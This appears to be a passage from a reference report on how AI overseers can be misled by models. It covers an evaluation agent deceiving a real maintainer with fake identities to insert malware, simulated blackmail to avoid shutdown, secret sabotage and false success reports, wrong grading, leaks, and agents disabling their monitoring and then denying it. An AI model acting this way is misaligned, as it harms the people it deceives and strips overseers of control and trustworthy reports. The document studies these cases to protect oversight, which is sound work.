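| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
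| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It used false identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations, but Semafor points out that those incidents involved no obvious attempt to fool people.

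The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent wrongly linked the maintainer to its target because of a matching internet domain. It then needed someone who could approve code in that project. The published accounts don't suggest that it chose this person for being easy to fool.

The closest role in an AI company is an engineer who approves code. The agent also tried to plant instructions for AI coding tools that might read its contributions. An engineer who lets an AI assistant act on outside material could therefore lose control of a decision without believing anything false.

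Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, helped the maintainer by publicly warning that the change contained malware. As with the XZ Utils maintainer, the warning came from outside the project. Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it contained malware.

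Demir's doubt is the clearest sign that the deception affected anyone's judgement. His doubt arose because two people seemed to agree, when both were really the same agent. The faked colleagues at Arup seemed to confirm a payment in much the same way. Running the code gave Demir evidence that did not depend on how many people vouched for it. This was also risky because the agent briefly had access to his test environment, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Isolation presumably kept that access from causing harm.

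The maintainer refused, so this attempt failed, but we can't know whether they would have refused without the warning. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier.

### The conditions of the test

To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, as other evaluators commonly did. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its intended limits.

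Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions, which is a fair reason not to treat the incident as typical. But the conditions don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI reports that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. Outside evaluators and companies' own red-teamers also work with models whose safeguards are off, so conditions that were unusual for the public were fairly normal for some overseers.

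AISI's evaluators were also overseers, and they failed without being persuaded of anything. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. The activity began on 25 July, and the evaluators learned of it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI also says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

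An evaluator who decides what a model can reach from a test environment therefore has more influence than one who only writes up findings. AISI has since improved its monitoring and isolation, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly (AISI, 2026).

### What the agent believed

If the agent knew that its targets were real people, it was willing to deceive them to finish a task. The incident shows poor judgement about its surroundings if it instead took the maintainer for a character in an exercise.

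The evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a passage in which the agent concluded in its written reasoning that the website hosting the project was probably real, but the agent still appears to have treated the developers as part of the test. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

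Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the evaluation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, though less prominently. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

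Anthropic, the model's developer, published a separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By then it had already had to correct itself on a similar question. When it disclosed three incidents of its own in July, it called them closer to operational failures because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

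Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the recorded incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

This case comes closest to overseers at an AI company accepting a misleading account from a model. The people affected were researchers investigating an incident, and the account shaped what their company first told the public. Nobody has shown that the model meant to mislead them, and its reasoning was not addressed to them. They also found the error themselves after a longer investigation with better methods, but an analyst deciding whether to close an alert has neither the time nor the methods to do the same.

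### The later test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI turned its experience into a test of other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra faced hard cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so no real person could be harmed. The simulated targets included software developers in the same position as the maintainer.

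Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). In some of the attacks, Astra used fake identities and tried to win developers' trust.

A clearer instruction therefore removed about 97% of the behaviour. Whoever writes an agent's instructions has a lot of influence, then, though they may not think of the job as oversight. The remaining 0.4% is imprecise, since two cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%. It also applies only to hard tasks of this kind, where the model has a strong reason to look for another route.

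Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before acting (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. A company that sends automatic acknowledgements to its agents should make sure that none could be mistaken for approval, and that the agent's tools stay locked until a person has answered.

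In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 12% is much weaker evidence about real developers. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. In separate tests, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

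### Simulated blackmail

The target in the best-known simulation is an executive. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several companies worked as email agents at a fictional firm. Each model had access to compromising information about an executive who planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

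The threat was pressure rather than trickery, because the executive would know exactly what was happening, and it targeted the person with the authority to stop the model. The setting was highly artificial. The researchers placed the compromising information where the model would find it, included little else, and left the model few harmless ways to avoid shutdown. Because the executive was fictional, the study could measure how often models made the threat but not whether a real executive would give in.

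Models' suspicion that they were being tested affected these results too, but apparently in the opposite direction from the AISI incident, where Mythos 5 attacked while describing its targets as simulated. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where its reasoning treated the situation as real and in 7% of the runs where it treated it as a test. A simulation could therefore overstate or understate what a model would do to a real person, and nobody can correct for the error without knowing its direction.

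Newer models do better on the original scenario. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues mention in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Models may therefore behave well in a familiar test partly because they recognise it.

### The summer 2026 simulations

Lynch and colleagues also built scenarios that affected people in a wider range of roles. For each scenario, the table shows the behaviour they could count most clearly.

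| Simulated setting | People affected | Behaviour counted | Highest rate reported | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's training experiment | The project lead and team | Secretly changing the work | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20; ten other models, none |
| A start-up closing down | Investors and the company's lawyer | Altering records to hide a payment | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
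| Automatic grading of another model | Researchers who use the grades | Giving a wrong grade | Mythos Preview, 86% of 90 | GPT-5.5, 11%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% |
| An AI company misreporting a safety result | A junior researcher and the company's leaders | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, none |

In the training experiment, the model objected to the work, made it ineffective and reported success. In the main example, the project lead found out by asking specific questions about what had been run. In another run, the fictional team discovered the change by comparing files. Comparing files is safer than asking because it works even if the model keeps lying. Most of the other models that interfered told the team, so the people in charge could respond.

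Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested in a simulated security job, where it recorded a colleague as the approver of changes she had not authorised. Calling the supposed approver directly would expose this kind of false claim. The case is also a reason to keep approval records where agents cannot write to them.

The start-up case differs from the others because a dishonest founder asked for the help. The model carried out requests that an honest assistant should have refused, including one for a notice to investors that the company's lawyer had not cleared. A model that serves someone else's deception can let down a person who relies on an approval step, even if the model has no aim of its own.

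In the grading scenario, Mythos Preview had to mark whether another model had obeyed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the right answer was no, but the prompt said that such answers would be used to train refusals away. When the prompt said the opposite, Mythos Preview's errors fell from 86% to 17%. A stricter definition reduced them to 7%, mostly because Mythos Preview then declined to give a grade. Companies that replace human labelers with AI graders have fewer labelers to protect, but the researchers who trust the grades, some of whom may never read an individual transcript, become more exposed.

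In the last scenario, which has the most to do with influence over a person, a model had a legitimate safety concern but no permission to contact outsiders, and it steered a hesitant junior researcher towards contacting them. Like the attackers at Twitter, it turned to someone who had the access it lacked. Whether this was manipulation is debatable, since the evidence was genuine within the story and the model warned the researcher about the risk to her career. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count this kind of steering, so the table counts only disclosures by the model itself.

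An AI system played every human character in that scenario, including the junior researcher, so her agreement is not evidence of how often a real employee would agree. The researchers searched for settings that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, so the rates are not a fair ranking of the models. With only 20 runs each, a model with no recorded failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs on the training experiment.

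Apollo Research found less deception in a larger simulation described in OpenAI's system card. Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo did not consider the low rate substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned, partly because the model so often showed awareness of being tested.

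### Pressure and denial in ordinary work

Two cases happened outside any test. In the first, Lynch and colleagues recount, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected. The owner of such an agent chooses its instructions and permissions, so the case is weak evidence about how the underlying model would behave elsewhere. But it does show that an overseer can still be exposed to manipulation after correctly refusing an agent's work. Inside a company, a reviewer may need a manager's support as well as the authority to refuse.

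The second case involved OpenAI's own agents. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company had disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing it. The people at risk were those who relied on the monitoring and on the agent's answer, probably including engineers and security analysts. OpenAI evidently learned that the denial was false, but it is unclear whether anyone believed it before then.

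OpenAI said the behaviour might be excessive but harmless persistence, but it had not found a satisfactory explanation. The agent's denial may have been an attempt to conceal something, or just an inaccurate account of its actions. Either way, the case shows the risk of closing an alert because the agent says nothing happened. Records that the agent cannot change are a better basis for that decision.

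### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

A model can influence a tester without any sign of trying to. Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer and, in our terms, a red-teamer, because his work included testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for discriminatory and hateful language. Over months of conversation he became convinced that the system was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. Managers examined his evidence and rejected it. In June 2022 Google placed him on paid leave, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules. He then took his case to the press, and Google dismissed him in July.

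LaMDA learned from human writing and conversation, in which people often describe their feelings. It would therefore have produced such descriptions whether or not it had feelings, so they were poor evidence for Lemoine's conclusion. Nobody has shown that the model had a goal that his belief would serve. The case is better described as influence than as manipulation, at least if manipulation requires intent.

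The outcome still resembles one of the simulated failures, because concern raised by a model led an employee to disclose confidential material. Lemoine had long contact with LaMDA but no authority to change its treatment on his own, and the colleagues who reviewed his claim disagreed with it. A tester in the same position might also become reluctant to report faults or run tests that seem cruel, although there is no evidence that Lemoine did. Companies could reduce this risk by rotating people who spend long periods with one model and by giving them a way to raise such concerns.

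### Willingness, success and the lack of rates

The AISI incident shows that a current model can try to deceive a real person without being asked to. Models have done the same to project leads, executives and junior staff, but only in simulated settings. No single percentage is useful for describing how often this happens, because the rate depends heavily on conditions. For example, one change to Astra's instructions altered it thirtyfold.

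There is much less evidence that AI systems have succeeded in manipulating people. The maintainer refused the code, and Demir doubted himself but reached the right answer. Anthropic's investigators accepted a misleading account for a time, and Lemoine was fully convinced, but neither case showed that the model intended to mislead. None of these cases shows an overseer at an AI company approving something dangerous because a model set out to deceive them. The absence of such a case is not very reassuring, because experiments on persuasive skill suggest that models have the ability.

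Successful manipulation is probably underrepresented among known cases. An overseer who believes a false explanation has no reason to report it, and AISI discovered its incident through unusual network traffic rather than a complaint. Both maintainers worked on public websites where outsiders could see what happened, but an agent that misled an access administrator in a private message might leave no public trace. The absence of cases involving administrators is therefore weak evidence of how exposed they are.

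These cases also lack a count of everyone a model tried to mislead, so we can't calculate a success rate for each role from them. One refusal by one maintainer is statistically consistent with a success rate as high as 95%. A company would need about 59 independent refusals in a row from people in the same role to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such attempts succeed.

Even AISI's 122 runs were not independent trials. The 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the actions also never presented a person with a decision.

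Companies could collect better figures from their own work. They already record many of the requests that agents make to engineers and administrators. If they also recorded which requests turned out to be misleading, who received them and what that person decided, they could begin to compare how exposed different roles are. The records would have to include requests that people refused as well as those they approved.

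## How the roles rank, and how far the ranking can be trusted

No company has published how many misleading requests its overseers received and accepted, so for now any ranking has to rely on estimates of the four factors in exposure: bad advice, acceptance, checks by other people, and harm.

### A formula for exposure

Multiplying the four estimates gives the harm to expect from one person in a year:

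yearly expected harm = *N* × *p* × *m* × *h*

*N* is the number of decisions a year on which the model gives the person wrong advice, deliberately or not. *p* is the chance that the person accepts the wrong advice, and *m* is the chance that nobody else catches the mistake. *h* is the harm from one uncaught mistake, in any unit that is the same for everyone.

In an invented example, an analyst gets wrong advice 1,000 times a year and accepts it 1% of the time. Colleagues miss a fifth of these mistakes, and each missed mistake does one unit of harm. The analyst scores 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 = 2. An executive gets wrong advice on four decisions a year and accepts it 5% of the time. Others miss half of these mistakes, and each missed mistake does 100 units of harm. The executive scores 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. If each missed mistake by the executive did only 10 units of harm, the executive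 would score 1 and rank below the analyst.

The executive and the analyst would tie if the executive's mistakes were 20 times as bad as the analyst's. In the fraud records, executives' median loss was about nine and a half times that of staff, which would put the analyst ahead. The executive's lead also depends on *p*. The other three factors multiply to 200 for both people, so the executive scores five times as high only because executives are five times as easy to mislead in the example.

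The analyst makes two uncaught mistakes a year and the executive makes one every ten years. The company would soon learn from experience that its analysts have a problem, but it could go a decade without learning anything about its executives.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies almost the same formula to a lender that decides 1,000 credit applications a month. In its invented example, 3% of decisions are faulty, and each faulty decision that takes effect costs $50,000. The monthly loss is $1,275,000 if 85% of the faults take effect and $225,000 if human reviewers catch all but 15%. The saving depends on reviewers being very good at catching faults. If they caught only 39%, the share of hidden defects that people fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, the loss would be $915,000.

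Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report breaks risk down in a similar way, into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm left unmitigated. thezvi calls this an accounting identity and accepts it only if someone could measure the parts. The same caveat applies here. Multiplying an average *p* by an average *h* will also understate the harm if a model's most serious deceptions are its most convincing ones.

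Researchers have measured *p*, but not for these jobs. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to an AI's suggestion 34% of the time when it was wrong and 48% of the time when it was right. Using 34% for every role would be a mistake, because persuasiveness depends on the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models ranked by how much they manipulate in one task ranked differently in another, so a model that rarely misleads engineers could still be good at misleading administrators.

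### Scores for the six roles

The scores below are for one person in each role. For *N*, low means fewer than 10 wrongly advised decisions a year and high means more than 100. For *p*, low is under 3% and high is over 30%. For *m*, low is under 10% and high is over 50%. Harm is low if one mistake makes almost no difference, medium if the company can usually repair it, and high if it may be permanent. The scores and both rankings that follow are this reference's own judgement.

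| Role | *N* | *p* | *m* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and boards | Low: company documents | Medium: guess, with one experiment | Medium: company documents | High: guess, with fraud records |
| Access administrators | Medium: guess | Medium: guess, with attack reports | Medium: guess, with company rules | High: attack reports |
| Researchers and engineers who approve work | High: survey and company documents | Medium: experiments and survey | Medium: guess, with survey | Medium: company experiment |
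| On-call engineers and security analysts | Medium: guess | Medium: guess, with medical experiments | Medium: guess, with incident reports | Medium: guess |
| Red-teamers and outside evaluators | Low: guess | Medium: guess | Medium: company documents | Medium: incident report |
| Labelers | High: company figures | High: experiment | Low: arithmetic | Low: arithmetic |

Half of these entries are guesses or partly guesses. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) notes that tables like this are popular in many fields, although little research has tested whether they improve decisions. Cox also proved that such a table can rate a smaller risk above a larger one even when its entries are right (the blog Eight to Late, 2009, explains the proof). With the bands used here, someone with a *p* of 35% (high) and an *m* of 12% (medium) lets through about 4% of bad advice. Someone with a *p* of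 25% and an *m* of 45%, both medium, lets through 11%.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how access administrators handle requests from models, so their scores rely on attacks such as the one on Clorox's help desk. The harm from a wrongly approved request is easier to judge, because a company can cancel a permission but cannot recall a copy of its model weights. Anthropic's two-person rule covers access to the weights. An administrator's score would fall most if the second approver worked from the original records and decided before learning the first approver's answer.

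Anthropic's executives approve two to four Risk Reports a year and also decide on individual models. Deloitte reports from its 2026 human capital survey that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, though this figure covers business in general. The closest experiment on how executives respond to AI is *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), which asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. This is weak evidence because it concerns one company's shares, and a sudden rise in the price would have favoured the optimists.

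Outsiders sometimes catch problems that executives miss. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But Anthropic had already approved the report. The best protection for executives is an independent assessment by people who have examined the evidence themselves, delivered before the executives decide.

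Engineers who approve models' work often see faulty output. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and 39% often got plausible but incorrect output. Yet 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Other checks may not catch many of the mistakes either, because only 21% of the developers relied on another developer to review agents' code, and 38% relied on automated tests. A third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers, so checking is probably better at an AI company.

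Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, though this may only reflect how careful those developers already were. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, while rarer kinds of approval show the exact changes or the whole plan. For engineers, the most useful safeguard is to ask for fewer approvals and show the exact effect of each one.

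A model can mislead an analyst only about activity that someone has noticed. According to thezvi, models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three of these cases led to break-ins at real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts, more than any team of analysts could read, and identified four evaluations in which models had reached the internet. Failures that never raise an alert keep an analyst's *N* down without making the company safer.

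Most alerts that do reach an analyst are false alarms, so an agent's innocent explanation is usually true. That also lowers *N*, but it probably raises *p*, because analysts learn to trust such explanations. Anthropic lists reviews of code changes among its "blocking interventions", which can stop an action in advance, but it classes its offline monitoring as asynchronous, so an analyst who responds to offline monitoring can only limit the damage. Analysts would benefit most if the agent were paused automatically until they had checked records it cannot alter.

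Outside evaluators may depend heavily on a company's own account. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Relying on one document exposes reviewers to manipulation more than the veto does, because they would inherit any false belief its writers held. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a change announced the same month that gives METR's researchers access to internal systems. Red-teamers who decide what a model can reach during a test are more like access administrators, as the AISI incident showed. For most other evaluators, direct access to the original records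 would lower the score most.

Each labeler scores low because one person among the roughly 50,000 on Anthropic's feedback platforms has almost no effect on training. This small influence outweighs both the number of wrong answers labelers see and how often they accept them. Safeguards therefore make sense only for the group as a whole. The most effective would be an audit by people with more time and better sources, focused on the subjects labelers are least able to check.

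### Testing the order for one person

Executives and access administrators are plausibly the most exposed individuals, followed by approving engineers, on-call staff, red-teamers and labelers. The invented values below produce that order. In them, *p* is 5% for everyone except labelers, because nobody has measured how *p* differs between these jobs.

| Role | People | *N* | *m* | *h* | Score per person | Score for the whole role |
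|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access administrators | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Executives | 2, deciding together | 4 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Approving engineers | 200 | 400 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 800 |
| On-call staff | 30 | 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Red-teamers and outside evaluators | 20 | 4 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Labelers | 50,000 | See below | See below | See below | Under 0.01 | 18 to 94 |

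The numbers were chosen to fit the ranking, so they can't confirm it, but they show how much an estimate would have to change to reverse it. The engineer makes four uncaught mistakes a year and the executive makes 0.1, so the executive ranks higher only if an executive's typical mistake is more than 40 times as bad as an engineer's. The fraud records suggest a much smaller multiple. But releasing a dangerous model could easily do more than 40 times the harm of a bad code change, which usually takes a few days to repair. This ranking puts executives above engineers because it assumes the company cares most about severe and permanent harm. If the company cares most about ordinary losses, engineers should rank higher.

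Administrators and executives are too close to rank reliably. If an administrator's second approver judges independently and has the same 5% chance of accepting bad advice, *m* is 0.05 and the administrator scores 5, half the executive's score. If the second approver follows the first approver half the time, as in the earlier calculation, *m* rises to 0.525 and the administrator scores about 52. A company could therefore move its administrators from second place to a clear first by letting the second approval become a formality.

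On-call staff rank below engineers mainly because of the guess that they get fewer misleading explanations. If an analyst got 1,000 a year instead of 100, the analyst's score would be 10, the same as the executive's. Companies keep logs of alerts and agents' explanations, so they could check this guess more easily than most of the others. The order of on-call staff and red-teamers is also uncertain, since one evaluator who wrongly clears a dangerous model might do more harm than the table's estimate. Labelers' last place is much more certain, except in specialties where a handful of people supply all the ratings.

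Job titles also hide large differences between people. Suppose five of an engineer's 400 badly advised decisions concern the software that monitors the models, and a mistake in any of those five does 100 units of harm. Those decisions raise the engineer's score from 4 to about 9.

Habits also differ from person to person. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Two engineers with the same title may therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are, so a company should look at what each person approves and how.

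### The order for whole roles

Engineers move into first place when a company adds up the scores of everyone in each role. At 4 points each, 200 engineers score 800, and executives would match that only if an executive's mistake were 8,000 times as bad as an engineer's. The expected total is the same whether engineers make the same mistakes or different ones, but shared mistakes make the worst years worse because one convincing falsehood could fool many reviewers in the same week.

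Labelers' scores can't be added up in this way, because a rating matters only through its effect on the overall pattern, so it makes more sense to treat the whole workforce as a single voter. Suppose that each year a model learns to give convincing wrong answers on 20 subjects, that later tests miss half of the resulting faults, and that each missed fault does 10 units of harm. The workforce's score is then 100 times the chance that the majority accepts the wrong answer. In the earlier example of 25 raters, that chance was about 18% when each rater accepted 41% of wrong answers and about 94% when each accepted 65%, which gives scores of about 18 and 94.

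Labelers therefore rise from last place to third or fourth. They matter most in subjects where the typical labeler is wrong more often than right.

The order for whole roles, from most to least exposed, is approving engineers, access administrators, labelers, on-call staff, executives, and then red-teamers and outside evaluators. Executives fall in this ranking because there are so few of them and they decide together. The order changes with the size of the company. At a start-up with five engineers and five administrators, the administrators would rank first.

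A safeguard that takes about the same effort for each person, such as an hour of an independent expert's time before a decision, does the most good in roles with the highest score per person. When one software change protects everyone in a role, as a better approval screen would, the score for the whole role is a better guide.

### Rare decisions by leaders or frequent approvals by staff

The case for ranking leaders first is that their decisions are consequential and hard to test. People also seem to rely on AI most when they are least sure of themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants solved reasoning puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they switched to it 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. The researchers made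 this comparison after the fact and the sample was small, but the gap is large. If vague questions leave executives unsure, a confidently worded summary from a model could strongly influence their decisions.

Leaders may not be as easy to steer as this suggests. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cites field and experimental evidence that managers and workers often depart from an algorithm's recommendations, depending on their beliefs, incentives and freedom to decide. An executive usually has days to think and colleagues to consult, and peers improved the forecasts in the Nvidia experiment. Boards, employees and outside reviewers can also object. An executive who is sure of the answer may resist a model's bad advice, but could also dismiss a correct warning.

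The argument for ranking busy staff first starts with how often they have to approve something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that problems with users' review of the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to act without asking, accepting the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action.

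More approvals can even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has already approved about 300 harmless ones when a malicious request arrives. The first reads carefully, while the second clicks "approve". These results come from modelling rather than from tests on people, but they suggest that removing harmless requests could lower *p* by leaving the reviewer with more attention for the requests that matter. *N* would not change, because it counts only wrong advice, but halving *p* would still halve the score.

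Critics of this view can point out that most approvals concern small things a company can undo. Experienced users may also supervise agents differently rather than less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. That could be a sensible use of attention if they interrupt at the right moments. An AI company can also confine its agents to a sealed environment, which many of the users in the file reports evidently had not done.

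The evidence for the second view is stronger, partly because frequent decisions are easier to study. Researchers can observe thousands of approvals in a month, while a company's leaders may make only a few major release decisions in a year. The lack of data on leaders doesn't show that they are safe. Specialists also disagree. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of eight experts that produced no agreed ranking of these roles.

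The two views differ mainly on whom to blame, and less on what to protect. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes an alert, an engineer leaves the incident out of a safety report, and an executive approves a release based on that report. Attributing the full harm to each of them would count it three times. Attributing it only to the executive would direct the money to the person who had the least chance of discovering the mistake. A company can avoid both errors by finding, for each harmful outcome, the point where an independent look at the original evidence would most likely have stopped it. In this example that point is the alert, because the analyst was the last person who had the logs open.
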